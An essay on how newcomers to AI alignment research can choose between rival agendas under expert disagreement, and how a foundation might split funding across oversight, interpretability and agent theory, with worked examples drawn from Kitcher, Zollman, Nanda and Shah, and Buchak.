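Before a meeting, a foundation should ask each adviser to write down both an inside view, formed before deferring to anyone, and an all-things-considered view. It should combine the inside views. A large gap between an adviser's two views shows that the adviser is relying on someone else, so the foundation can ask who that is and avoid counting that person twice. A newcomer can ask researchers the same questions in conversation.

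The advisers should answer before they talk to each other, and ideally before they read the same briefing. Discussion still helps, because people learn about evidence they missed and can correct each other's mistakes. But Dietrich and List point out that once a group has shared its information, there is no longer a case for multiplying its members' estimates, and averaging them fits better. If the foundation collects estimates before and after the meeting, it can see whether everyone moved towards the best argument or towards the most senior person.

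A funder should also sample across schools of thought before counting how many advisers hold each view. Suppose ten advisers from one school give estimates that average 0.6, and single advisers from two other schools give 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging all twelve people gives 0.54, while averaging the three schools gives 0.37. If errors within the large school correlate at 0.5 and the schools are independent of one another, the ten advisers provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Giving their average the weight of 1.8 people produces a combined estimate of 0.42.

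These weights are rough, and working them out more precisely may not help. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple averages often do as well as more sophisticated methods, because estimating each expert's skill and correlation from a few past forecasts introduces new errors. Someone also has to decide what counts as a school. Two people who make the same argument in different words belong to one school, and a group shouldn't get an equal share of the weight just because it disagrees with everyone else. If 0.37, 0.42 and 0.54 would all lead to the same grant, the foundation doesn't need to choose between them. Otherwise, it would learn more by finding a second adviser from each of the small schools than by adjusting the weights.

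## How a newcomer can choose an agenda while the dispute is open

However carefully the graduate combines other people's opinions, he may well end up where he started, at 50% for oversight, 30% for interpretability and 20% for agent theory. Unlike a foundation, he has to pick one, because if he split his week among all three he would probably never get good enough at any of them to help. If he picks interpretability, he may spend years on work that he thinks will probably turn out not to matter, but he can do it wholeheartedly without fooling himself about the odds.

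### Believing, assuming and working

A newcomer can believe that an agenda is more likely than its rivals to make advanced AI safe. He can also accept it in Elgin's sense, using it as a working assumption in his research without having decided whether it is true. Or he can work on it without believing or accepting it, like an engineer who builds software for an interpretability team and has no opinion about whether the agenda will succeed.

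People who do all three at once easily forget that the three can differ. An interpretability team assumes that researchers can break a model's internal activity down into parts that people understand. If the graduate joins the team and keeps reopening that question, he will not finish his experiments, so he should take the assumption for granted when he plans his week. But like Rosa, he should still tell a foundation how likely he thinks the assumption is to be true. He should also drop it when he is deciding whether to stay, because he adopted it to get work done, and it isn't evidence that the work is worth doing.

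*Rational Hypothesis* defends a similar attitude towards controversial questions in general. Its example is Sophie, a conscientious philosopher who holds a disputed view about whether what we can know independently of experience is meaningfully distinct from what we can know only through it. She may give her preferred answer priority in her inquiries, which benefits both her and the search for truth. The graduate can go further and organise his work around an answer he doesn't prefer.

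Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, thinks that separating belief from pursuit isn't enough to justify pursuing a theory one considers less likely. A scientist who only wants to hold true beliefs herself should apparently pursue the theory she thinks is most likely, since working out a false theory will tend to lead her to more falsehoods. Pursuing a less likely theory makes sense only if she also cares whether the field finds the answer and can see that other people are already working on the more likely one. Most newcomers to alignment do care whether the field finds the answer, since they benefit from safe advanced AI just as much when somebody else's agenda made it safe.

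### How many people each method needs

Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography gives each of them a better chance than guesswork and model-building, so they all use crystallography. But only model-building can reveal this molecule's structure, so they never find it. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, yet the group would have done better if a few of them had tried the less promising method.

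The same thing can happen with ten alignment researchers and two methods, only one of which can succeed. If n researchers work on a method, its chance of success is 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ) for the first method and 0.3(1 − 0.8ⁿ) for the second. These chances approach 60% and 30% as n grows, and each additional researcher on a method adds a fifth less than the one before. Because the methods can't both succeed, the field's total chance of success is the sum of the two.

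| Researchers on the first method | Researchers on the second | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.27 |

The tenth person on the first method adds only 1.6 percentage points. If she became the first person on the second method instead, she would add 6, even though everyone thinks the first method is twice as promising. How much she can contribute depends on how many people are already working on a method as well as how likely it is to work.

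Kitcher derives the best split for return curves of this shape. If N researchers are available, p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings (here 0.6 and 0.3) and k measures how quickly additional people help, the number who should work on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In this example, k is about 0.22, which gives 6.6, and the best whole number is seven. Researchers in a smaller field should spread out less across methods. If there are four or fewer, all of them should work on the first method, because it still has so much room for more people.

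The formula doesn't give anyone a reason to choose the second method, but Kitcher suggests that ambition might. Suppose the researchers care only about a prize for solving the problem, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A researcher can then improve her odds by leaving a crowded method for a less crowded one. Under the right conditions, a community of prize-seekers comes close to the best split. With the numbers above, though, nine would stay with the first method and only one would switch, because a second researcher who switched would slightly lower her own odds. That gives the field a 58% chance of success, which is better than if they all followed their beliefs but short of the possible 62%.

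Michael Strevens developed this line of thought in 2003, in work on the custom of giving most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. As Cocchiaro and Trpin summarise his result, scientists who seek credit spread across more research programmes than scientists who seek only the truth, which makes someone more likely to find it. Credit may work differently in alignment. Nobody is about to get credit for making a far more capable system safe, so a newcomer's reputation depends on papers and jobs in the next few years. Those are easier to get in agendas that already have many reviewers and employers, so ambitious newcomers may be drawn to the agendas that are already popular.

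Newcomers can also overcorrect. If ten graduates read that agent theory is short of people and all move into it the same year, the shortage will be gone. In Kitcher's model, researchers know how many others are working on each method and what its prospects are. He defends this assumption as an idealisation of the ordinary sense that a method has too many or too few people. Newcomers can get that sense by asking around. But others who have examined such models doubt that the conclusions hold when scientists know much less.

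The first few people on a method may also achieve very little until enough others join them. Kitcher considers this case too, using a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If the second method needed five people to reach its full 30%, the first would add about 3 percentage points and the third about 9. A lone newcomer would then gain little by choosing the less popular method. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory head to move the whole laboratory to it. A graduate can't do that, but can look for a neglected agenda that has a small working group, and might then be the third person on it instead of the first.

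### Groups that agree too soon

Researchers can also converge on one method because they talk to each other so much. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) describes a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman introduced in 2007, in which scientists repeatedly choose between two actions. Each scientist has a credence that the second action is better, and she uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to update it on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. In the version described in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), the first action succeeds half the time and the second slightly more often.

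Scientists in Zollman's model always take the action that currently looks better. If everyone sees everyone's results, the whole group may give up the better action after a run of bad luck. Nobody then produces the results that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections take longer to agree, but in Zollman's simulations they were more often right when they did.

Suppose three laboratories each run ten trials of a new method that works 60% of the time, though they don't know this. They know the old method works 50% of the time, so they drop the new one if it works in fewer than half the trials. If they pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that all three drop it. If each looks only at its own trials, each has a 17% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all three do is only about 0.5%. At least one will almost certainly carry on, and can later show the others that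 they gave up too soon.

However, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for example because there are few scientists, little data in each round and hardly any difference between the two actions. On easier problems, groups that shared everything did just as well and agreed sooner. A newcomer shouldn't take Zollman's model as a reason to avoid reading colleagues' results.

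The model is more useful for what it shows about commitment. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues used a similar model in *The Mix Matters* to ask whether conciliating harms research. They simulated groups of 3 to 12 scientists choosing between two methods, with success rates of 50.1% and 50.0%. All the scientists shared their data. In some groups they ignored each other's credences, and in others they all adopted the group's average credence after every round.

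When scientists always worked on whichever method they thought better, groups that averaged their credences found the better method significantly less often. Averaging gave their members the same credences, so they all worked on the same method and learned nothing more about the other. But averaging did no harm when scientists tried the other method just 0.5% of the time. It did little harm when they switched only after the other method had looked better for 50 rounds. In that case, groups of ten that averaged found the better method in 93.1% of runs, compared with 95.7% for groups that didn't.

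So the graduate can freely adjust his credence in response to his colleagues' opinions, as long as he doesn't change projects each time. Justin and colleagues stress that their model is highly idealised, and that the best policy varies between fields because trying another method can be cheap in psychology and extremely expensive in experimental physics. Still, their result answers the common objection that a field of conciliators would all end up doing the same work, since this happens only if people work on whatever they currently find most credible.

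The philosophers Hallsson and Kappel also see a use for stubborn beliefs. People tend to look for arguments that support what they already think. Hallsson and Kappel argue that this bias can divide up the work when people who disagree deliberate together, because each side searches for evidence the other would have missed. The group then tends to reach better-supported beliefs. Hallsson and Kappel conclude that this benefit can give a person a reason to stay confident when others disagree.

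One puzzle they discuss shows how this might work. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. You have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Someone who chose the 4 is unlikely to look for reasons against it, but someone who chose the 7 will readily supply them.

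This works only if the two sides argue with each other. If interpretability researchers talk only to each other, nobody is looking for the arguments they missed. The benefit also comes from searching for arguments and defending them, and the graduate, like Rosa, can do both without raising his credence. So he has a good reason to find a critic who works on a rival agenda and defend interpretability against her as well as he can.

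### Where alignment differs from these models

Kitcher assumes that any answer a method delivers is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". Chemists can usually check a proposed structure. But if an interpretability team claims it can read the aims of a far more capable model, nobody may be able to tell whether this is true until the model acts on those aims.

This could reverse the case for dividing researchers. Suppose developers will use the first method unless the second has clearly succeeded. With seven researchers on the first and three on the second, the first has a 47% chance of working and the second has a 15% chance. The second method's success helps only if people recognise it. If the chance that they would is below 42%, the field would do better with all ten researchers on the first method than with the seven-three split. Below 27%, moving even one researcher from the first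 method to the second would do more harm than good. Dividing the field therefore makes most sense when somebody is also working out how to tell whether a method has succeeded.

When Kitcher applies his analysis to theories, he assumes that a theory that overcomes all its problems is true, and he calls this assumption very optimistic. But an alignment method could overcome every problem researchers can set for it on current models and still fail later. Such a false success could be worse than no success, because it might lead developers to build a system they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

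*Disagreements about Alignment* also argues that engineers don't need to examine their assumptions if they can build something and see that it works. Alignment researchers can't rely on this, because they could spend years building better interpretability tools without learning whether any such tool could show that a very capable system is safe. The graduate will therefore learn more from a productive first year about whether he is good at the work than about whether he chose the right agenda, so he should set aside some time to examine that choice.

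The assumption that only one method can succeed is probably wrong too. Developers might need interpretability to check the models that oversee other models, in which case both agendas would have to work. The graduate would then have even less reason to ask which is best, since one more person would do the most good on whichever part was holding up the rest. Alignment researchers may also have less time than Zollman's loosely connected groups, which could be slow to agree, because they need to settle the dispute before developers build a dangerous system.

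### Whether to form your own view

Neel Nanda writes that he struggled as a newcomer with the advice to form an inside view. He took it to mean that he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether advanced AI was dangerous and which agenda was best. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up on the field. He later came to think that newcomers overrate inside views, though he still gives four reasons for forming one.

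Nanda doubts that truer beliefs are a good reason to think independently, though they are the obvious one. It is easy to find people who are cleverer and have thought about the question for longer, and he expects that you would be right more often if you followed the majority vote of five leading researchers. Independent thinking also helps a community notice its mistakes, but he wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on that. He gives more weight to the quality of your research and to motivation, since it is hard to work on something you don't believe in.

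To show how research differs from belief, Nanda imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. Your all-things-considered view should perhaps give each a 10% chance of being right. But he thinks you will achieve far more if you pick one at random, adopt that person's views completely and work on their agenda, even if only one of the ten is correct.

His example depends on how research skill builds up. People usually need months on a topic before they contribute anything, so a tenth of someone's time may produce nothing. If it produced a tenth of the results, you could divide your time among all ten agendas and expect to achieve as much on the right one as you would by choosing a single agenda. One person therefore gets increasing returns at first from concentrating on an agenda, but a field gets diminishing returns as more people join the same one. So each researcher can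 reasonably specialise while the field as a whole spreads out.

The best-known reply to Nanda came from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who thought Nanda had put the emphasis in the wrong place. Shah considers the debate about whether deference leads to truer beliefs mostly irrelevant to doing good research, which needs a detailed inside view either way. He imagines a newcomer, Bob, asking an expert, Alice, what to work on. She says "robustness", meaning roughly that AI systems should behave reliably in unusual conditions. Alice has a detailed picture of what could go wrong and which kinds of robustness would help, but Bob doesn't. If he starts a project straight away, he will probably improve something she didn't mean.

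Suppose Bob concludes that impact regularisation, which discourages AI systems from causing large side effects, is more valuable than robustness. If he had to bet on whether he or Alice was right, he should bet on Alice. But he has to decide what to work on. Shah puts Bob's chance of making valuable progress at perhaps 1% on robustness, which he doesn't understand, and 50% on impact regularisation, which he does. Robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up for that difference, and it probably isn't.

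Shah made these percentages up, and the gap is surely smaller for many real projects. He also mentions a third option, in which Alice mentors Bob on her own agenda, and thinks it would probably do more good than the other two. Nanda largely agreed and said he had undersold the value of inside views to researchers, partly because he was also writing for people going into policy and operations, who can often do good work without them.

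Together, Nanda and Shah give newcomers fairly clear advice. A newcomer can choose a first agenda largely by deferring to other people, where the conditions for deference hold, and then build a detailed view of that agenda while working on it. Shah calls this a pretty reasonable strategy, though he wants people who are choosing between agendas to understand more than one of them. The two disagree about how to form views. Nanda advises people to do research and talk to researchers, and suggests spending about 10% of their time in the long run on high-level questions. Shah formed his own views largely by spending months alone reading and thinking, and he doubts that experiments can teach anyone much about AI risk as a whole.

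Nanda also recommends learning to explain a researcher's view in terms she would accept before judging it. A recent simulation gives some support to keeping rival views separate. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, modelled scientists who each hold two theories of combustion, with separate predictions and a separate degree of support for each theory. Half of the scientists could measure how much gas a burning substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. The other half could measure its change in mass, which only the oxygen theory predicted correctly.

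When the scientists told each other only what each theory predicted, the gas group went on favouring the wrong theory. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Sharing support worked because the mass group had evidence that could distinguish the theories. In alignment, perhaps nobody has such evidence about far more capable systems, in which case sharing support would only spread an opinion. So when a researcher tells the graduate how confident she is in her agenda, he should ask what she has seen that a supporter of the rival agenda would not have expected.

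A newcomer may be too embarrassed to ask why AI is considered dangerous. In 2026 someone who had spoken one-to-one with roughly 75 fellows on five AI safety and governance programmes reported that many couldn't make the case that AI is dangerous without appealing to authority. They found it deeply uncomfortable to admit this to a mentor on a selective fellowship, so they absorbed the general outlook of the people around them, picked a project and produced a paper, and never went back to the question of why the work mattered. One reader replied that a fellow who can't say why advanced AI threatens humanity should perhaps say that he doesn't know whether it does.

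This is one writer's impression, drawn mostly from people in AI governance, and he or she admitted to projecting a bit. The writer also conceded that a fellowship that presses people for results is probably better than one that produces 30 confused people and no papers. But the claim is plausible, and a newcomer loses little by acting on it. In the first week, he can tell his supervisor which parts of the argument for the project he doesn't understand. If the supervisor can't explain them either, the newcomer has learned something about the project.

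### Choosing a first project

A good mentor can keep a newcomer from repeating Bob's mistake of acting on a single word from Alice. Nanda thinks the point of a mentor is to give newcomers a way of thinking they can use for the many small decisions in a project until they develop their own. But newcomers will also absorb the mentor's opinions, so they should choose a mentor mainly for how well she does research and how readily she explains her reasons, and give less weight to her confidence in the agenda.

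People disagree about how much weight to give personal fit. One alignment researcher's parting advice to a group of fellows was that they should usually put a problem's importance ahead of its fit with their present skills, because catching up with the latest work in a branch of alignment is relatively easy. This is good advice about present skills, which a graduate can change in a few months, but aptitude and interest are harder to change. A newcomer who has never enjoyed proving theorems is unlikely to be much use in agent theory, however important it is.

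Newcomers lose less by choosing the wrong agenda if their skills transfer to others. Someone who learns to train language models, design experiments and notice when a result is an accident of the set-up can use these skills in both interpretability and oversight. Those skills would help much less in agent theory, and the mathematics of agents would help little with running experiments. Nanda explored the field through three internships in a year, in mathematical theory, fairness in machine learning and interpretability, before he took a job in interpretability. He knew he could go back to finance if none of them worked out.

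Switching is also easier early on. If it takes the graduate two months to catch up in a new agenda and he then stays for five years, he has lost about 3% of his time. Later he will have colleagues who rely on him, a reputation in one area and perhaps students of his own. Kitcher mentions the difficulty of retraining as one reason scientists may not move to the fields that need them. The graduate should therefore look hard at the alternatives in his first year or two.

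He has three realistic options. He could work on oversight, but largely alone, because the supervisors he approached have no room for him. An interpretability team has offered him six months with an experienced researcher. Someone he knows would supervise him in agent theory, though he isn't a strong mathematician. For each option, he assumes that agenda is the one that matters and guesses the chance that he would add something useful that others wouldn't have done anyway.

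| Agenda | Chance that it is the one that matters | Chance that he would add something useful if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Interpretability | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Agent theory | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The table rules out agent theory for him, but the other two options, at 12% and 10%, are too close to rank using guesses like these. He therefore decides by what he would learn. Six months of close supervision would make him better at both interpretability and oversight, while six months alone might teach him bad habits in both. He takes the interpretability place, though he still thinks oversight is the most likely of the three to matter.

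Before he starts, he writes down what would change his mind. A supervised place in oversight would easily be enough, since it would only have to raise his chance of adding something useful there from 20% to above 24%. So would evidence that oversight was more than twice as likely to matter as interpretability. Such evidence might be that the team's method worked well on one model but failed on the next, larger one, for a reason that seemed likely to get worse as models grew. He would also leave if, after six months, his supervisor thought he had little talent for the work, or if he still couldn't explain in his own words how the team's success would make anyone safer.

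He expects to become fonder of interpretability simply by spending every day with people who believe in it. So he gives a copy of the list to a friend who works on oversight and asks her to go through it with him in six months, before he agrees to stay on.

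## When disagreement is a reason to spread funding

The foundation with $10 million has the same credences as the graduate (50% for oversight, 30% for interpretability and 20% for agent theory). Its advisers disagree, but not knowing who is right isn't enough reason to fund all three. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* compares this to choosing between two lottery tickets, one with a 60% chance of winning and one with a 50% chance. The second might win when the first loses, but someone who wants the best chance of winning should still put all her money on the first.

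The comparison holds as long as each extra dollar achieves as much as the one before, but the tenth million dollars spent on a research agenda usually achieves less than the first. How widely a funder should spread her money depends largely on how quickly these returns fall.

### How returns decide the split

Suppose the foundation wants to do as much good as it can expect to do, and for now that nobody else funds these agendas. Let f(x) be the good that x million dollars would do in the agenda that turns out to matter. The foundation should then choose the three grants, which add up to 10, so as to maximise

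0.5 f(x₁) + 0.3 f(x₂) + 0.2 f(x₃)

A funder can find the best split by moving money from one agenda to another as long as the next dollar would do more expected good there. The best split depends on the shape of f.

| Returns | When an extra dollar does half as much good | Oversight | Interpretability | Agent theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Never | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | After spending has quadrupled | 6.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
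| Logarithmic | After spending has doubled | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The grants are in millions of dollars, rounded. With constant returns, moving a dollar from oversight to interpretability always reduces the expected good, so the foundation should move none. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is the credence divided by the money already spent, so the grants are proportional to the credences. With square-root returns, they are proportional to the squares of the credences, which gives the most likely agenda a larger share.

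Nobody knows the true returns curve for an alignment agenda, but a funder loses little by getting it somewhat wrong. If returns follow the square root and the foundation splits its money 5, 3 and 2 anyway, it does as much good as the best split would do with 3% less money. If it gives everything to oversight, it does as much good as the best split would do with 34% less.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives some reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns. He imagines a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with how useful their solutions would be. Suppose ten problems take a month each, ten take ten months, and ten take a hundred. If researchers start with the easiest, each batch takes ten times as much work as the last and yields roughly the same benefit. He finds a similar pattern when researchers know which problems offer the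 best value. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, returns fall a little more slowly.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. Agent theory is a small field, and some of its supporters may be hoping for one such discovery. He argues, though, that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty also often grows roughly logarithmically. Logarithmic returns are therefore a fair starting assumption for a funder with no better information, but an unreliable one for the first few grants in a new agenda.

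### What conciliation changes

Disagreement affects the split by changing the funder's credences. Suppose a trustee starts at 80% for oversight and 10% for each of the others, and an adviser she regards as a peer starts at 20%, 50% and 30%. If she gives his opinion equal weight, she ends up at 50%, 30% and 20%. With logarithmic returns, she would have given 8, 1 and 1 million before they spoke, and would now give 5, 3 and 2 million.

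With constant returns, conciliating either leaves her allocation unchanged or moves the whole budget. Here she gives oversight all $10 million both before and after, even though she has taken her adviser just as seriously. If he had been 90% sure of interpretability, it would have become her favourite too, and she would have given it the whole budget.

Conciliation can also concentrate money. If a trustee with 50% credence in oversight meets a peer with 90%, she moves to 70% and should give oversight more money. So disagreement is a reason to spread money only if it makes the funder's credences more even and returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, the totals would be the same if she and her peer each split half the money according to their own credences, but separate budgets for rival worldviews raise other questions.

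### Money that is already there

The split of 5, 3 and 2 assumes that nobody else is funding these agendas. Suppose other funders already give $30 million to oversight, $3 million to interpretability and $1 million to agent theory. The foundation's $10 million brings the total to $44 million, and under logarithmic returns the ideal division would be $22 million, $13.2 million and $8.8 million. Oversight already has more than its share, so the foundation should give it nothing. The other two agendas have $14 million between them, including the foundation's money. A three-to-two split of that total is $8.4 million for interpretability and $5.6 million for agent theory, so the foundation should give them $5.4 million and $4.6 million.

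The foundation is right to give none of the new money to oversight, even though it thinks oversight is the agenda most likely to matter. Oversight would deserve some of the money only if the foundation's credence in it exceeded 68%. If returns grew with the square root of funding, oversight would still get nothing, though only by a narrow margin. Kitcher used the same reasoning to assign some of his chemists to the less promising method.

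In practice, funders have trouble finding the figures for such a calculation. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders, which together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money would come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The list counts some grants twice and breaks the money down by funder, not by agenda. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own products. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, most of them at the companies, work full-time on improving models' behaviour through further training, so a charity would struggle to add much to that work.

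*Stop donating to AI safety research* makes a serious case that individual donors should switch to political groups, because research funding is more crowded. American tax law severely limits lobbying by ordinary charities. Other non-profits can lobby freely, but donors can't deduct gifts to them. According to the essay, two research and training charities received more than $30 million and nearly $40 million. The biggest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million.

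The essay is probably right that lobbying is short of money compared with research, but it overstates its case. It counted only three policy grants among the 158 it found from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and a reader named five more recipients. The industry's spending shows that companies think lobbying works, but it also means that another $100,000 may achieve little against opponents with a thousand times as much. An agenda can be short of money because it doesn't work, so a donor still has to estimate what her money would change.

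Other donors can also change their spending in response to hers. *Philanthropic diversification* points out that donors who all choose the best option at the same time can overshoot. If five foundations each made the calculation above without talking to one another, they would give interpretability $27 million and agent theory $23 million. The three agendas would then have $30 million, $30 million and $24 million, when the best division of that money would have been $42 million, $25 million and $17 million. The foundations could avoid this by coordinating before they make their grants.

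### What a small donor should do

A donor with $10,000 gets nearly constant returns, because her gift hardly changes any agenda's total funding. In the crowding example, the next dollar does twice as much expected good in agent theory as in interpretability, and 12 times as much as in oversight. Giving $10,000 to agent theory lowers the value of the next dollar there by about 1%. So she should give all of it to agent theory, even though she thinks that agenda is the least likely to matter. Interpretability would become as good a choice only after agent theory received another $1 million.

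*The one charity theorem* argues that if total good depends smoothly on what each charity receives, a small enough sum should almost always go to a single charity. The world still needs many approaches, so Giving What We Can suggests that each donor count what a charity adds to the worldwide mix, then give everything to the one that scores best.

Small donors can sometimes pay for things that large foundations avoid. *We need unhobbled donors*, by someone who works in AI safety communications and policy, says these include new projects, political work and anything that might embarrass a big institution. It also notes that direct gifts to an American political campaign are limited to $7,000 per donor, so anyone who wants to give campaigns more than that must split the money between candidates.

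### When spreading doesn't help

Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a minimum size. Suppose each agenda needs $4 million for a team and its computers, and square-root returns apply from there on. If the foundation is the only funder and splits its money into $5 million, $3 million and $2 million, the two smaller grants achieve nothing, and it would have done better to give everything to oversight. The best split is $6 million, $4 million and nothing. If the foundation still wants to support agent theory, it should look for another funder to share the cost.

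Two agendas may also be useful only in combination, as interpretability and oversight might be. Suppose each million dollars spent on an agenda adds five percentage points to the chance that it will be ready, and the two chances are independent. If the foundation gives all $10 million to one agenda, the chance that both will be ready is zero. With an 8–2 split it is 4%, and with an even split 6.25%. The even split remains best if one agenda gains only two points per million. In this case, greater optimism about one agenda is no reason to give it more money, and the foundation should spread its funding even though the returns to each agenda are constant.

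The opposite problem is that several agendas may fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. A single safeguard with a 1% chance of failing would then be safer than all ten.

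A funder's grants can also fail together if they rely on the same assumption. Suppose three agendas each have a 40% chance of success. If the chances are independent, funding a second agenda raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 40% to 64%, and a third raises it to 78%. Now suppose all three assume that current models are a good guide to later ones, and this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has an independent 80% chance of success, and otherwise none of them works. Each still has a 40% chance overall, but the second agenda now raises the chance of at least one success only to 48%, and the third to just under 50%. After the second grant, the funder should look for work that doesn't need this assumption.

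Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they might fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and having weaker models supervise stronger ones shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate had a rather different set from representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Together, these two covered nearly every failure except a model drawing the wrong lesson from its training. The comparisons rest on Dung and Mai's own judgments, which they call highly exploratory. But they suggest that a funder could support all of the first three techniques and gain little variety, while debate and representation engineering might be a useful pair if they prove compatible.

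Finally, each side may think the other's work does harm. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) describes donations meant to increase the chance of a global ban on superintelligent AI until it is proven safe. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) explained the preference for policy by citing a high probability that alignment research won't finish in time. Someone with these views might also believe that safety researchers who work with AI companies make those companies look responsible and so help them go faster. The researchers might reply that campaigns make companies stop listening.

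Suppose the foundation is 60% confident that the campaigners are right. If they are, each million spent on campaigning does one unit of good and each million spent on work with companies does one unit of harm. If the researchers are right, these effects are reversed. Giving all $10 million to the campaigners has an expected value of two units of good. An even split has a value of zero whoever is right. If the foundation were 50% confident, it should support neither and spend the money on something both sides value, such as independent testing of models.

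Real conflicts are rarely this simple. Public pressure may even help safety staff gain influence inside a company, so that the two kinds of work support each other. Before splitting money between opponents, a funder should ask each side how much damage it thinks the other does, and compare that with the good it claims for its own work.

### Whether caution is a good reason

People often spread their donations, as they do their savings, to avoid a very bad result. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) defends this practice. In Buchak's example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either one or two units of good, depending on facts the donor doesn't know. Returns are constant, so a donor who cares only about expected good never has a reason to prefer splitting.

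But Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose one of the charities is more effective than the other, and it is equally likely to be either. If the donor gives everything to one of them, she is sure of two units and has a 50% chance of two more. A cautious donor might give that chance a weight of only 25%, making the gamble worth 2.5 units to her. If she splits the money, she gets three units for certain, so she prefers to split.

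Splitting can also appeal to someone who can't settle on a probability. Suppose one adviser says the first charity has a 30% chance of being the better one, another says 70%, and the donor can't choose between them. If she gives everything to the first charity, she can expect between 2.6 and 3.4 units of good. If she splits, she gets three whichever adviser is right. This works because only one of the charities can be the better one. If each charity's chance of doing well were unrelated to the other's, splitting wouldn't reduce her uncertainty.

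In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) objects that people are entitled to be cautious on their own behalf but not when choosing for others, so a donor should maximise other people's expected welfare. He thinks donors may have good reasons to split their donations in some more complicated situations, but he doesn't count risk aversion among those reasons.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) ask what a cautious donor wants to protect. Mustafa has $1,000 to give to two health charities and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting the money cuts the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%. That matters if he wants to be sure he helped, but it matters much less for the world, because the effect of his $1,000 is a tiny part of all the good and bad things that may happen.

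Caution about one's own contribution can even make the world worse. In another of their examples, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, but if both donors choose it, one of them is certain to succeed. Two cautious donors therefore save four lives with some harm, while two bolder donors save four with no harm. Likewise, if two foundations each pay the overheads of two agendas to be sure of funding one that succeeds, they may do worse than if each had funded only one.

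Buchak accepts that caution doesn't always favour splitting. If other donors are already giving much more to the first charity, a cautious donor who cares about the total result should give everything to the second. But she thinks caution remains a reason to spread sums that are large compared with everything else at stake, such as all the money that people donate. Coefficient Giving is in a similar position in AI safety, because it can't count on smaller funders to balance its grants.

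Even so, caution about how the world turns out gives a funder little extra reason to spread grants if she cares only about whether AI causes a catastrophe. With only two possible outcomes, she should choose the grants that make catastrophe least likely, however much weight she gives it, and a risk-neutral funder would choose the same ones. Caution changes the choice only when there are outcomes in between, such as a disaster that kills millions but leaves civilisation standing. Most funders should therefore base decisions about spreading grants on diminishing returns and be somewhat suspicious of the wish to have backed a winner.

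### Paying for evidence instead

The foundation could pay someone to find out which of the rival agendas is right instead of spreading its money across them. Suppose it is again the only funder and returns grow with the square root of spending. A team offers to test whether oversight still works on the next, larger generation of models. The method has an 80% chance of passing if oversight is the agenda that matters, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

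Before the test, a pass and a fail are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the credences after the test, and the grants are calculated from the squares of those credences. The table assumes the test costs $1 million, which leaves $9 million for grants.

| Result | Credences in oversight, interpretability and agent theory | Grants in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80%, 12%, 8% | 8.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
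| Fail | 20%, 48%, 32% | 1.0, 5.6, 2.5 |

On average, the foundation does about 10% more good this way than by splitting the full $10 million at once. The test is worth running as long as it costs less than $2.5 million.

But tests this informative are hard to find for questions about far more capable systems. The best cruxes from the adversarial collaboration on AI risk would have changed people's views only slightly. If oversight would have a 55% chance of passing when it matters and a 45% chance when it doesn't, the test is worth about $90,000. That is still 0.9% of the budget it would guide, so the test might be worth $9 million to funders with $1 billion between them. They should share the cost and publish the result.

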